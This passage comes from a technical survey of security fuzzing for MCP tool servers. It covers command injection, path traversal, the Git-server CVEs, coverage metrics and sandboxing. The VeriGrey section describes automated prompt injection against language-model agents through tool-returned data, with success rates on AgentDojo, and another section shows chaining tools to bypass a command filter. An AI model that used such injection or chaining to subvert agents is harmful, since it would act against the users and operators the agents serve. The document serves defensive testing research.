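Command injection accounts for 121 of the findings, but the evidence for it is also weaker than for most of the other categories. ChainFuzzer counts a command injection when the test value influences the arguments of a function that starts a command. The repaired `convert_file` would also meet this condition. The other four categories are code injection, SSRF, database injection and template injection, so the study provides no figures for path traversal.

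### Tool sequences in place of code coverage

Code coverage is much less useful when the target is an agent. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriGrey* that an agent can execute the same code whether it reads a file or overwrites one. That choice happens inside the language model, where branch coverage doesn't record it.

VeriGrey records the sequence of tools that the agent calls and keeps each prompt that produces a new sequence as a seed. It then makes one variant of that seed, plus one more if the agent called a tool for the first time and one more if one tool followed a different tool for the first time.

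The system tests for prompt injection through data that tools return, not for unsafe handlers. Zhang and colleagues evaluated it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents for office work, travel, banking and messaging. They ran a separate test for each of 97 user tasks, with an average of 8.7 attack goals per task and at most 100 runs of the agent.

With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attack goals, compared with 37.7% for a black-box fuzzer. The researchers wrote that fuzzer themselves, modelling it on a published system whose code was not available. VeriGrey's advantage was smaller with two other models, at 47.4% compared with 36.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81.7% compared with 67.6% for Qwen3-235B.

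Recording tool sequences accounted for only part of the improvement. Without this feedback, VeriGrey still achieved 59.6% of the goals with GPT-4.1. Removing its prompt rewriting caused a larger drop, to 44.0%. The feedback helped most with the goals that AgentDojo classes as hard, where success fell from 43.3% to 21.6% without it. These goals usually take more steps, so there are more new tool sequences for the feedback to reward.

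Zhang and colleagues' feedback could also help a tester of tool servers reach tools that an agent rarely uses. But it covers only the tool call, not what the handler does next. A call to `convert_file` leaves the same record whether the handler builds a shell command or passes a list of arguments, so a tester looking for command injection would still need a hook on the sink.

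## What testing has found in real tool servers

Three studies have tested enough tool servers to show which flaws occur in practice, but their results differ sharply. ToFu found 64 path traversal bugs and only three command injections. *VIPER-MCP* found more command injections than any other type of flaw, counting only flaws whose type is public. Corvus, which scans servers over the internet, found signs of injection on about one server in eleven.

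| System | What it tested | All findings | Path traversal | Command injection | SSRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | 273 open-source servers | 253 verified bugs on 118 servers | 64 | 3 | 7 |
| *VIPER-MCP* | 39,884 open-source repositories | 106 new vulnerabilities | 23 of 66 | 34 of 66 | 8 of 66 |
| Corvus | 414 internet-facing servers | 68 advisories | Signals on 24 servers | Signals on 38 servers | Signals on 29 servers |

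The rows use different units. Ananto and colleagues count distinct bugs that they reproduced by hand. The split by class for *VIPER-MCP* comes from an appendix where Sun and colleagues list the flaws that have CVE numbers (identifiers in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). They report 67 CVE numbers, but the appendix has 66 entries, one of which combines SSRF and path traversal. Padilla counts servers per category, and Corvus's "command injection" category also covers database queries.

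*VIPER-MCP*'s findings are not purely the work of fuzzing either. Source-code analysis chose the targets, and the runtime tests then confirmed them.

### Shell strings built from arguments

Sun and colleagues describe two command injections in detail, and in both the malicious value was passed in a file path argument. One was in bytebot, a desktop-automation agent with about 11,000 stars on GitHub. Its file-writing tool inserted the destination path into shell commands that began with `sudo`, so an injected command would run with full administrator rights inside the agent's container.

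The other was in context-sync, whose `git` tool put the path between double quotes in a command string and passed that string to Node's `execSync`. The quotes keep a path with spaces together, but a double quote inside the path ends the quoted part early, and the shell can then interpret what follows as commands.

A fuzzer that chose payloads only from these tools' descriptions might try path traversal on both and never send a shell separator.

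The usual repair is to pass the program and its arguments as a list, as in the second version of `convert_file`. Sun and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three defences they saw across the repositories. The other two are accepting only values from a fixed list, and resolving a path before checking that it stays in the allowed folder. A fixed list can include unsafe values, and a path check can run too early, whereas an argument list leaves no shell to inject into. A value in an argument list can still act as an option, which is how one of the flaws in Anthropic's Git server arose.

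Of the 34 command injections in the appendix, 27 were in JavaScript or TypeScript servers and seven in Python ones. Path traversal was almost evenly split, with 12 of 23 in Python. A likely reason is that Node's `exec` and `execSync` always run their string through a shell, while Python's `subprocess.run` uses one only if the developer asks for it. Even if JavaScript servers are more numerous, that would not explain why path traversal shows no such imbalance. JavaScript developers also don't seem much more likely to write code that starts other programs. Ananto and colleagues searched 1,404 repositories for such code and found it in 33% of the JavaScript ones and 31% of the Python ones.

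### Paths that no code checks

Path traversal usually has a simpler cause. The handler opens whatever path it receives. Ananto and colleagues found this in many servers that read or write a file the caller names, such as note stores, media converters and "memory banks", which keep an agent's notes between sessions. *VIPER-MCP* found it in a PromptX tool that reads Word documents.

In ToFu's tests, UltimateCoderMCP deleted files on the test machine that were outside its workspace, and obsidian-mcp followed a fuzzed path out of its vault, the folder that holds the user's notes.

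The fix is a check like `inside_workspace` on every path the server handles. If several tools share one function for opening files, a single check there can fix them all. ToFu raised ten reports on mcp-media-processor, which manual review reduced to one path traversal bug. On paper-search-mcp, by contrast, 20 reports came down to 19 separate bugs of several classes, about 8% of ToFu's total.

Some tools have no set folder for a containment check to enforce. A general file manager, for example, may be meant to reach the whole disk. Ananto and colleagues rated a bug as low impact if the harm was limited or the tool's documentation already described the behaviour. They do not report how many of the 253 bugs were low impact, so the 64 path traversals may include some that a maintainer would decline to change.

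### Paths inside URLs and page cursors

Sometimes the path is only part of an argument. Suppose the notes server had a tool that accepted a link such as `https://notes.example/open?id=42` and read the matching file:

```python
from urllib.parse import urlparse, parse_qs

def read_linked_note(url):
    note_id = parse_qs(urlparse(url).query)["id"][0]
    with open(WORKSPACE + "/" + note_id + ".txt") as f:
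        return f.read()
```

The developer expects a number, but nothing enforces that. If `id` is `../private`, the handler opens `/srv/private.txt`. The schema cannot catch this because the whole argument is still a valid URL. Converting `note_id` to an integer before building the path would prevent this. Where identifiers can contain letters, the handler can check the finished path with `inside_workspace` instead.

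*VIPER-MCP* found a path traversal flaw in lanhu-mcp, a server that handles project messages. One of the server's tools takes a project URL, extracts the project identifier, and joins it to a file path without checking that the identifier is a number. A fuzzer that sends only bare traversal sequences would miss the flaw, because the tool can extract an identifier only if the payload is inside an otherwise normal URL.

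In a related case, the screenshot tool accepted a local-file address from ToFu. When Ananto and colleagues replayed the call by hand, the tool returned pictures of folder listings as well as single files. The fix is to accept only web addresses and refuse those that lead to private networks.

Pagination cursors may also allow path traversal. Because the server issues the cursor, a developer may forget that a client can change it. If the server stored a folder position in the cursor and reused it unchecked, it would be open to traversal. The public evidence for this variant is still thin. Padilla reports path traversal through cursors in "multiple deployments" but describes no example, and Corvus looks for it through a change in reply length, which is a weak signal.

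### Anthropic's Git server

Argument injection and path checks that miss links are less common in the published results. ToFu has a check for each, but neither fired in the first full run of its ablation experiment. Both checks work only in Python servers, and testing how a handler treats links requires a suitable link to exist on disk before the call. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that these flaws are rare.

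The clearest examples come from `mcp-server-git`, one of Anthropic's reference MCP servers, which agents use to inspect and change Git repositories. The public vulnerability catalogue gained three entries for it on 17 December 2025.

**CVE-2025-68143** was a flaw in `git_init`, a tool that created new repositories. According to GitLab's copy of the project's advisory, the tool accepted any folder that the server process could reach. The server's other tools required an existing repository, but a caller could run `git_init` on an ordinary folder and then use those tools there. The maintainers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 instead of adding a check, because the server was meant to work only on existing repositories.

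**CVE-2025-68145** was a missing path check. The `--repository` setting was meant to confine the server to one repository. Docker's *CVE-2025-68145*, which reproduces the advisory, explains that the server never compared this setting with the `repo_path` argument in later calls, so a caller could name a different repository. The fix resolves both paths, including symbolic links, before checking that the requested path lies inside the permitted one.

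A standard list of traversal payloads could easily miss this flaw. A value such as `../private.txt` doesn't point to a repository, so Git would fail and the reply would look like a refusal. The tester has to create a second repository outside the permitted one and request it by its path.

**CVE-2025-68144** was an argument injection. The tools `git_diff` and `git_checkout` passed their arguments straight to the Git program, which treated a value with a leading dash as an option. Docker's *CVE-2025-68144* says that this allowed a caller to overwrite arbitrary files, because one of Git's options names an output file. In outline, the repaired `git_diff` works like this:

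```python
def git_diff(repo, target):
    if target.startswith("-"):
        raise ValueError("not a Git reference")
    repo.rev_parse(target)      # fails unless target names something in the repository
    return repo.git.diff(target)
```

The first check rarely rejects a legitimate value, since Git does not allow branch names to begin with a dash. The second is stricter because it uses Git to verify that the value refers to an existing commit or branch, which almost no hostile string does.

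The advisories recommend version 2025.12.18 for these last two flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, was written before the release and gives 2025.12.17 instead.

All three advisories credit the same user of HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, but the credits don't mention a tool or method. The catalogue record for CVE-2025-68145, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists its discovery as "UNKNOWN". So there are no grounds for attributing the discovery of the three flaws to fuzzing or code review.

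INCIBE rates all three as medium severity, which describes the possible harm rather than the chance of an attack. On 22 October 2026, GCVE listed an estimated 7% probability that attackers would exploit CVE-2025-68145, higher than for about 94% of catalogued flaws.

### Two later escapes from the repository

The December repairs left another way to reach files outside the repository. According to GitLab's copy of a further advisory, the `git_add` tool, which stages files (marks them for inclusion in the next commit), accepted relative paths containing `../`. A caller could therefore stage a file from outside the repository, then commit it and push it to another machine. The flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), dates from 25 February 2026.

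The flaw arose because the server called a function in GitPython, a Python library, that did not check whether relative paths stayed inside the repository. The Git program does make that check, so version 2026.1.14 calls the program instead. This fix goes against MITRE's general preference for library functions over external programs. Calling a library function avoids the shell, but the function may lack checks that the program performs.

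MCP-FSD also detects this flaw, as described earlier. The advisory credits a HackerOne user, who contributed the repair as well.

The most recent escape involved Git's own kind of link. In most repositories, `.git` is a folder that holds the history, but it can also be a text file that points to a folder elsewhere. Rulestack's blog post *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (2026) describes an advisory of 28 October 2026 about such files. If a folder inside the permitted repository contained a `.git` file pointing elsewhere, tool calls could read and change a repository outside the boundary. Version 2026.10.28 fixed the flaw.

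The check added in December 2025 would presumably have accepted that folder, because it was inside the permitted repository. Resolving symbolic links makes no difference, since the operating system treats the `.git` file as ordinary text and only Git follows the pointer in it. A reliable check must determine which repository Git will use and test that location.

Sun and colleagues note that a containment check works only if it comes after every transformation of the path, and in this case the last transformation happened inside Git. The same principle applies to any handler that passes a path to another program.

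### SSRF, log injection and reflected output

More than two-thirds of ToFu's verified bugs are reflected output or log injection. Reflected output, the largest class with 115 bugs, becomes dangerous if a web page or another program later displays the text and treats it as code. Encoding the output for the place where it will appear fixes the bug.

Another 58 bugs are log injections, in which a value containing a line break can make one log entry look like two. Removing or escaping line breaks before writing the entry prevents this. Ananto and colleagues rate the flaw as low impact when the log is only debugging output.

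SSRF is rarer in ToFu's results but potentially more serious, because the server may be able to reach internal services that the attacker cannot. *VIPER-MCP* and Corvus also report it. The safest fix is to allow requests only to listed destinations, which suits a tool that contacts a few known services better than one meant to fetch any web page.

### Why command injection ranges from 1% to half of the findings

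Command injection makes up about 1% of ToFu's verified bugs and about half of the classified *VIPER-MCP* flaws. The shares differ partly because *VIPER-MCP* covers only three classes, so its total excludes reflected output and log injection. But even among the 74 ToFu bugs in those three classes, only three (4%) are command injection.

The design of ToFu's checks is another part of the explanation. Its input-side check for shell characters runs only on arguments with command-like names, and its tracers work only in Python servers, so neither method applies to an argument called `path` in a JavaScript server. The flaws in bytebot and context-sync are of this kind, and most of the command injections reported in *VIPER-MCP* were in JavaScript or TypeScript. ToFu might still report such a tool for path traversal if the tool accepted a `../` sequence.

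The few command injections that ToFu did report were probably of a different kind. In the first full run of the ablation experiment, three of the four candidates came from a check for inputs that evade a list of blocked commands. This check targets tools designed to run commands, which Sun and colleagues exclude.

*VIPER-MCP*'s split is also uncertain because the appendix omits 40 of its 106 vulnerabilities, 39 because they had no CVE number and one for no stated reason. At least one of the 40, the flaw in lanhu-mcp, is a path traversal. If most of the others were too, path traversal would be the larger class. The flaws with CVE numbers may also be unrepresentative, since researchers and maintainers could have dealt with the most severe ones first.

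The overall rates differ even more than the shares. ToFu found bugs on 43% of its 273 servers, while *VIPER-MCP* found roughly one new vulnerability for every 376 repositories. ToFu started with projects that had at least ten GitHub stars and counted only servers that started correctly and completed at least one call. *VIPER-MCP* divides by every repository collected and does not report how many of those servers were successfully run. It also counts only previously unreported flaws that produced an observable effect through an agent.

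*VIPER-MCP* tested both ToFu's 273 servers and the large collection. On ToFu's servers it confirmed 11 exploits, four of them in tools meant to run code. The other seven give a rate of about 2.6%, nearly ten times the rate in the large collection. Some of those flaws may already have been known, which would inflate the difference, but the choice of servers clearly matters a great deal. One possible reason is that servers that work without a login tend to handle local files and programs, where command injection and path traversal are most likely.

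Corvus's figures are harder to compare with either. It covers only servers that answered over the internet, which leaves out many local servers. The 38 servers in its injection category gave heuristic signals such as a slow reply or an error message, and Padilla advises treating these counts as estimates. Manual review rejected about one in five of ToFu's candidates, even though ToFu had more evidence.

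The 68 advisories are stronger evidence because Padilla checked each one by hand, but they cover every vulnerability class that Corvus tests. The three advisories that the paper describes in detail are a database injection, an SSRF and a prompt injection, so Corvus adds little to what the other two studies show about shell injection and path traversal.

Together, the studies found command injection and path traversal in many working servers, including popular ones. They do not show which flaw is more common in tool servers generally.

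### Reports, repairs and the servers that remain

Sun and colleagues reported all 106 vulnerabilities to the affected developers. The 67 CVE numbers add substantially to the public record. When the researchers searched two vulnerability databases for earlier flaws in MCP servers, they found only 63 that were in a supported language and that they could reproduce. However, a CVE number doesn't show that a flaw has been repaired, and the paper gives no count of repairs. It also masks the CVE numbers, which makes it hard to look up what happened to a particular server.

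Padilla filed the 68 advisories through GitHub with a 90-day embargo. When the paper appeared, 19 were public and the other 49 were still under embargo, with a further batch planned for October 2026. Ananto and colleagues describe no disclosure process for their 253 bugs.

Many developers who receive these reports work alone and have no procedure for handling them. Padilla found that some released a fix within a day and others did not answer for weeks. A few had abandoned projects that were still running on the internet.

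It can also be hard to tell whether a server is safe or has just disappeared. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 had disappeared three days later. The same code may reappear at another address with the flaw still in it.

A published fix does not reach every user. The configuration in the Git server's instructions starts it with `uvx`, a program that downloads and runs Python packages, without specifying a version. As rulestack points out, users therefore have to check which version they are running to know whether they have the October fix.

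## How much of a tool server a fuzzing run reaches

ToFu found no verified bugs in 155 of the 273 servers it tested, but some of those servers barely worked during the test. On `mcp-sitecore-server`, it called all 123 tools, and only one ever returned success. The rest failed at login, according to Ananto and colleagues. The run was complete when measured by tools called, but it tested very little of what the server does.

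### Seven meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" can refer to at least seven different counts. For each count, the table shows what a tester can miss even with a perfect score, using the vulnerable notes server and its tools `read_note` and `convert_file` as the example.

| What the tester counts | Meaning | What 100% can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tools listed | Tools in the reply to `tools/list` | Everything, since no handler has run |
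| Tools called | Tools that received at least one call | A handler that never ran because every call lacked a required argument |
| Tools that succeeded | Tools that returned at least one result without an error | A failed conversion, because `convert_file` ignores the converter's errors and returns empty text |
| Code executed | Lines, branches or blocks that ran | The path traversal, because `todo.txt` and `../private.txt` run the same lines |
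| Sinks reached | Dangerous operations, such as `open`, that ran | The same flaw, because `open` also runs for `todo.txt` |
| Properties checked | Security rules that the fuzzer tested with suitable values | Command injection, if the fuzzer has rules only for file paths |
| Sequences tried | Orders in which the fuzzer called the tools | A flaw that needs a particular value as well as a particular order |

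Suppose a fuzzer calls each tool ten times, always with `todo.txt` or `report.odt`, and both files exist. Both tools succeed, and the calls execute every line of both handlers and reach both sinks. The fuzzer still misses both flaws because these inputs test no security property. A single call to `read_note` with `../private.txt` reaches only one of the two tools and about half of the code, but it exposes the path traversal if the fuzzer has a suitable oracle.

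MCP Server Fuzzer's *MCP Server Fuzz Results & Fuzzer Testing Guide* describes a run on a chart-drawing server in which the fuzzer found 25 tools but tested only 14, five of them with a single call each. Of the 50 calls, 49 failed, so only one tool returned a success. The guide lists the 49 failures as vulnerabilities, but many were error messages about wrong types, missing fields or empty arrays, which is how a server should respond to invalid input.

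The same guide reports much better overall figures for a server that controls the Chrome browser. The fuzzer tested all 26 tools, and 90% of the calls succeeded. But each tool received only five calls, too few to try even one value from each of ten payload classes.

"Coverage" can also refer to the protocol itself. The overview page of MCP Server Fuzzer advertises "protocol coverage", meaning that the program tests all the major types of protocol message. A run could achieve that even if every tool call failed. In agent testing, Zhang and colleagues count the sequences of tools an agent calls.

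ToFu has 74 checks, and 35 of them fired on at least one tool in the first full run. The other 39 may have had nothing to find, or the fuzzer may never have sent a value that would trigger them. Ananto and colleagues favour the first explanation for the ten of their tracers that recorded nothing suspicious. Some of the operations those tracers watch are rare. For example, only 4% of the Python repositories contain code that loads serialized Python objects. That figure may be too high for tools, because the search also matched code that no tool can reach.

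### From 1,404 repositories to 273 servers

ToFu's main results come from 273 servers, but Ananto and colleagues started with 1,404 Python and JavaScript repositories that expose at least one tool. Most of the losses came before any fuzzing:

| Stage | Repositories | Share of the 1,404 |
|---|---|---|
| The source code exposes at least one tool | 1,404 | 100% |
| The server installed and returned a tool list | 482 | 34% |
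| ToFu executed at least one tool call | 417 | 30% |
| At least one call succeeded | 273 | 19% |

The first step removed 922 repositories that failed to build or exposed no tool over stdio. The next two steps removed another 209 whose servers needed credentials or other services, or crashed on startup.

Huang and colleagues started a larger share of servers than ToFu's 34%. They tried 7,222 local open-source servers and started 86% of those written in Python and 73% of those for Node, the usual platform for JavaScript servers. Part of the gap is probably because they had already removed remote services and unavailable code from their list. Differences in how the two teams installed the servers may explain some of the rest. The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of languages.

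In the same study, servers written in other languages were much less likely to start. Only 34% of the C# servers, 24% of the Go servers and 12% of the Rust servers started. Programs in these languages usually have to be compiled first, which gives an automated installer more chances to fail. Published fuzzing results therefore provide little evidence about tool servers written in Go or Rust, and ToFu does not support either language.

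Ananto and colleagues extracted 3,405 tools from the source code of the 273 servers, but each full run executed only about 1,500 of them, or 44%. That is about 6% of the 24,194 tools in the original 1,404 repositories. Some of the executed tools failed on every call, including 122 on the Sitecore server. On a server for Google's office software, only one tool succeeded, because the test machine had no Google account.

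The share of servers and tools with verified bugs depends heavily on the denominator. The 118 servers with verified bugs are 43% of the 273 servers but 8% of the 1,404, and the 343 affected tools are about 23% of those executed but 10% of those extracted. ToFu never tested most of the servers and tools included in the lower percentages, so those percentages don't estimate how common bugs are. The higher percentages apply only to software that ran without an account or a separate service.

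Even the 43% may be too high because of how the researchers selected the 273 servers. Their definition requires at least one tool to return success on an adversarial input. Taken literally, this would exclude any server that correctly refused every hostile value, so the total may omit some of the safest servers.

Source-code analysis does not need a working login. The Claude Sonnet 5 audit flagged seven of the Sitecore tools. Four put an unescaped item identifier into a URL, and two fetched a URL chosen by the caller. These may be real flaws, but ToFu could confirm them only with a working Sitecore installation behind the server.

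The wider comparison suggests this is ToFu's main limit. At least one of five other analysers flagged 88 servers on which ToFu had no verified bug. In about 63% of these cases, the server did not start under ToFu's harness, hung at startup, or rejected every input at a schema, credential or format check. It's unclear how a server among the 273 could fail to start, though perhaps it worked in one run and not in another. The other analysers' alerts may be false, so the 88 are not a count of missed bugs.

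Some flaws would stay hidden even if every call succeeded. Roughly a fifth of the servers flagged only by source-code analysers had flaws that produce no event a fuzzer can observe in a single call. One example is a race between two operations on the same file, which does harm only if another program acts at the right moment.

### When a coverage curve goes flat

Testers often stop a fuzzer when it no longer reaches new code. By this standard, ToFu's usual 60 seconds per tool looks almost sufficient. When Ananto and colleagues ran 34 of the servers for 24 hours each, 73% of the tools reached 90% of their final code coverage within the first minute, and 56% reached all of it.

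The 60-second runs found 231 of the 253 verified bugs. The other 22, or 9%, appeared only in the long runs, between 111 seconds and 70 minutes after ToFu started on the tool. But the remaining 239 servers never had a long run, so the total excludes any late bugs in them. In the long runs, 80% of the reproducible bugs first appeared within a minute. If the same is true of the other servers, a one-minute test misses closer to a fifth of the bugs ToFu could eventually find.

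The researchers plotted coverage over time for eight tools. Five kept gaining coverage after the first minute, and one of them, which compares players in a fantasy football game, went from 187 units to 495. None gained anything after about an hour. The researchers chose the eight to show different patterns, so five out of eight isn't an estimate of the share among tools in general.

A flat curve can also mean that the fuzzer is stuck. Suppose `read_note` requires a login token:

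```python
def read_note(note):
    if "NOTES_TOKEN" not in os.environ:
        raise PermissionError("log in first")
    path = os.path.join(WORKSPACE, note)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

If the tester has not set the token, the first call runs the `if` and `raise` lines, and later calls run nothing new. If the token is set, the first call for an existing note runs the rest of the handler. In both cases the tester sees coverage stop rising at once, although without the token the handler never opens a file.

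Counting successful calls easily distinguishes the two cases, so a coverage figure means little without that count. The error text also helps. Thousands of replies with the same message about a login or an unknown identifier suggest that the fuzzer needs better preparation rather than more time. Ananto and colleagues expect that seeds with valid identifiers would work on some of the servers that rejected every input.

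A new payload can still expose a flaw in a handler that has already run completely, as `../private.txt` does. How many flaws remain undiscovered is a statistical question, which the next section covers along with the differences between repeated runs.

### Code that the counts leave out

A coverage count depends on how the fuzzer measures coverage. For Python servers, ToFu counts edges (jumps from one block of code to the next) in the server's own package and the libraries loaded with it. For JavaScript servers, it uses V8, the engine that runs Node programs, to count blocks of code in the server's own files only, up to 1,024 blocks per tool.

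Translating the notes server from Python to JavaScript would change its coverage count even if the server's behavior stayed the same. The Python count might include hundreds of edges inside a document library, while the JavaScript count would exclude the equivalent library. A large JavaScript tool could also hit the limit, and its curve would then stay flat even if the fuzzer kept reaching new code. Ananto and colleagues therefore do not compare coverage between tools or languages.

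Neither count includes code that runs in another program. Many tools are thin wrappers around much larger programs. `convert_file` has only a few lines, and `convertdoc` does nearly all the work. Likewise, a browser tool may contain only a little code that passes instructions to the Chromium browser. A fuzzer could execute every line of such a tool but only a tiny fraction of the browser's code. Ananto and colleagues propose collecting coverage from the wrapped program as well, but each program would need its own instrumentation.

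The omission matters little for command injection, because the handler builds the unsafe shell command and a hook there can record it. Path traversal is harder to detect. Suppose the developer of `convert_file` passes a list of arguments but forgets to check the path. If `source` is `../private.txt`, `convertdoc` opens the private file in its own process. ToFu's tracer on Python's `open` would record nothing, because the Python code never calls `open`. The tester would have to find the file's contents in the reply or watch file access at the operating-system level.

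### Flaws that need an earlier call

ToFu tests one tool at a time, so it can miss flaws that depend on what an earlier call did. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, searched the source code of 10,121 MCP servers for both these flaws and flaws in single tools. Their system, SCAN-MCP, uses language models instead of fuzzing. The models read the code and propose ways tools could be combined, and automatic checks discard implausible ones.

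In the main example, one tool runs shell commands but refuses any command that contains a forbidden word. A second tool on the same server writes text files. A caller can use the second tool to write the forbidden command into a script, then use the first to run the script. The command that runs the script doesn't contain the forbidden word, so it passes the check. Fuzzing the command tool alone would not reveal this bypass unless a suitable script already existed.

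To measure how much such combinations matter, the researchers tried to confirm all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers. Analysts confirmed 124 by running the tools in an isolated virtual machine, and 19 of these flaws involved several tools. For each of the 19, the analysts reset the server and made only the final call, with the same privileges as before. None of the flaws appeared, even when the analysts also tried repeated calls and encoded values.

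As noted in the discussion of ChainFuzzer, testing the last tool directly fails when that tool needs something an earlier call creates. This was the case for all 19 flaws.

In the sample, single-tool tests would have missed about 15% of the confirmed flaws. That share could be quite different elsewhere. The 19 flaws came from only nine servers, and chains made up 13% of the reports in the sample but 31% in the full collection, where nearly all the reports are unconfirmed. SCAN-MCP considers chains of at most four tools, so the study provides no evidence about longer ones.

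Fuzzing every sequence of tool calls quickly becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. A server with 123 tools has 15,006 ordered pairs of different tools and about 1.8 million ordered triples. At ToFu's median speed of 43 calls a second, a fuzzer could try every pair once in about 12 minutes, but every triple would take about 35 hours. Those times cover only one set of arguments per sequence, and most sets would be useless because the later calls need a file name or identifier from the earlier ones.

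SCAN-MCP reduces the number by asking a language model whether one tool's output or side effects could matter to another. On the sampled servers, the model rejected 79% of the proposed links. A fuzzer could use a similar filter, and Ananto and colleagues suggest looking for identifiers that one tool returns and another accepts. That search would find the link between `create_basket` and `add_item` in the MCP shopping example, but it would miss the link between the script-writing tool and the command tool, which share only the file system.

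Even with a known sequence of calls, the tester has to control what is on the server before each run. If the notes server had a tool for deleting notes, a fuzzer might delete `todo.txt` while testing that tool and then get only errors from `read_note`. Huang and colleagues therefore reset the test state and replay the whole sequence, as they did for the Git flaw that appeared only after a second call.

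### Credentials, sandboxes and the tester's own machine

To reach more of a server, a tester has to give it what it would have in normal use, such as an account, real files and a network connection. The same access makes successful attacks more damaging. For example, a tester could log in to the Google server that ToFu mostly failed to exercise, but one of that server's tools sends e-mail. A one-minute test at 43 calls a second could send over 2,500 messages from the account. Using a disposable account reduces the harm to the sender but not to the recipients.

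Ananto and colleagues saw four servers affect their test machine. Two of the incidents, the file deletion by UltimateCoderMCP and the escape from the obsidian-mcp vault, were mentioned earlier. In the other two, tmux-mcp, which manages terminal windows, closed sessions it had not opened, and DesktopCommanderMCP started new processes without limit.

MCP Server Fuzzer's developers had also tested DesktopCommanderMCP, making five calls to each of its 23 tools. Of the 115 calls, 111 succeeded. In their guide, they describe most of the tools as reliable and name connection problems with one process tool as the main fault. The runaway processes in ToFu's test show that five calls per tool can miss important faults.

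To contain such effects, ToFu runs each fuzzer inside bubblewrap, a Linux program that restricts what other programs can see and change. The server can read the main file system but not write to it, and it gets a private folder for temporary files. This folder also stops parallel tests from interfering with one another.

The read-only file system can hide a missing path check in a JavaScript server. If a tool tries to write a file outside its workspace, the file system blocks the write and the tool returns an error. ToFu has no tracers in JavaScript servers, so it may treat the error as a correct rejection. In a Python server, the tracer would still record the attempt.

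Huang and colleagues' paired tests, with and without a sandbox, show this effect. Some replies to sandboxed calls contained an operating system error, which they call explicit containment. In silent containment, the reply was empty or did not include the secret. A tester who saw only such a reply could mistake the vulnerable tool for a safe one.

The 150 confirmed cases show that a fuzzer can lose real findings when its sandbox enforces the limit the fuzzer is meant to test. They don't show how often this happens, because a case counted as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped it. For the notes server, a tester can avoid the problem by putting both `/srv/notes` and a dummy `/srv/private.txt` inside the same container. The server can then read the dummy file outside its workspace but can't reach the tester's own files.

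Running a server in a container without a network connection prevents it from attacking other machines, but also stops any tool that needs a remote service from working. Zha and colleagues had a similar problem even though analysts prepared each server by hand. Some of their 26 unconfirmed reports could not be confirmed because the analysts had no login or storage service for the tool.

### Protections inside the fuzzer

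MCP Server Fuzzer adds protections of its own, which change the test more directly than an external sandbox does. MCP Server Fuzzer's *Safety Guide* describes three, including the argument filter mentioned earlier:

| Protection | On by default | What it does | What the tester may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument filter | Yes | Replaces values that match patterns for web addresses, scripts or risky commands, and can supply a made-up error in place of a reply | Any flaw that needs the original value |
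| File-path sandbox | No | Rewrites suspicious paths so that they stay in a chosen folder | Path traversal |
| Command blocking | No | Puts harmless stand-ins for browsers and desktop launchers ahead of the real programs | Anything that happens after the real program starts |

As described, the file-path sandbox would prevent the fuzzer from finding the flaw in `read_note`, because the fuzzer would replace `../private.txt` with a path inside the safe folder before sending the call. The argument filter could also keep the fuzzer from finding SSRF, because its patterns include ordinary `http` and `https` addresses. When the filter returns a fabricated error, the call never reaches the server, so it should not count towards any kind of coverage.

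Command blocking is less likely to hide injection. It substitutes stand-ins only for browsers and programs that open files on the desktop, so `echo injected` would still run. Each stand-in records the attempt and exits as if it had succeeded. A tool that opens a browser may therefore report success with no browser running, and the fuzzer never tests what the tool does with a loaded page. The stand-ins work only for servers on the same machine as the fuzzer.

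The project's two guides conflict on what the filter does. The safety guide says the filter rewrites dangerous arguments before they reach the server, but the results guide says that dangerous strings "were still delivered" and that the protections left payloads intact. In the result tables for all three servers, the blocked-calls column contains only zeros. The program may have changed between the two descriptions, since the log for DesktopCommanderMCP dates from September 2025.

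A tester can check a particular version of the fuzzer by running it against a server with a known flaw, such as the vulnerable `read_note`. If the fuzzer misses that flaw, a clean result on another server is only weak evidence that the server is safe.

### Testing servers that belong to other people

A tester cannot sandbox a server that belongs to someone else. Padilla tested live servers on the internet, where a careless call could damage a stranger's data or interrupt a service. To limit the risk, Corvus made only calls that should not change anything on the server. It also opened at most three simultaneous connections per domain on shared hosting platforms, and one to a server with its own address.

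Corvus has denial-of-service modules, which test whether a client can overload a server with batches of calls or very long replies. Padilla did not run them on live servers, so the study covers only nine of its ten vulnerability categories. The lack of findings in the tenth is not evidence of how well the servers would cope with overload.

The rules also weakened some of the evidence in the other categories. Padilla could not plant a secret file on a stranger's machine to check for path traversal, and avoided retrieving real data. The SSRF test therefore relied on response times, which left the 11.9-second reply discussed earlier ambiguous. For tools that run commands, Padilla sent only harmless `echo`-style probes, which would have missed a flaw that shows only in a changed or deleted file.

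Padilla confirmed 640 servers but fully audited only 414 (65%). Some of the others refused every request or broke the connection, some sent malformed replies, and some had gone offline before the audit began. Servers that refuse unknown clients are probably better protected than those that answer them, so the audited group may look less secure than the full 640. Padilla notes that there is no way to bound this bias.

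The study also omits servers that require a login, since Padilla did not use or try to obtain credentials. Thirty-four of the 414 servers did have OAuth, a common login system, so Corvus may have tested only what they offered without a login. Local servers are missing too. They may be the majority of MCP servers, and they are the kind that ToFu tests.

Corvus audited only about 2% of the MCP endpoints on the internet, which the search company Censys estimated at over 21,000 in May 2026. The endpoints online also change so quickly that anyone who repeated the scan would test a partly different set.

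The most dangerous servers seem to last longer, and so to be more likely to turn up in a second scan, although the numbers are small. Padilla had rated 41 of the servers confirmed on 21 July as critical, and only nine of them (22%) were gone three days later, compared with 42% of all confirmed servers.

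## Comparing fuzzers and estimating what they miss

A fuzzer's miss rate is the share of existing flaws that it fails to find, so calculating it requires knowing how many flaws exist. The vulnerable notes server has three, since both tools allow path traversal and `convert_file` also allows command injection. A fuzzer that reports only the injection misses two of the three. Nobody knows the total for a real server, so researchers test fuzzers on sets of servers with known flaws, and the miss rate they measure depends heavily on how they choose the set.

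### *VIPER-MCP* and its 130 vulnerable servers

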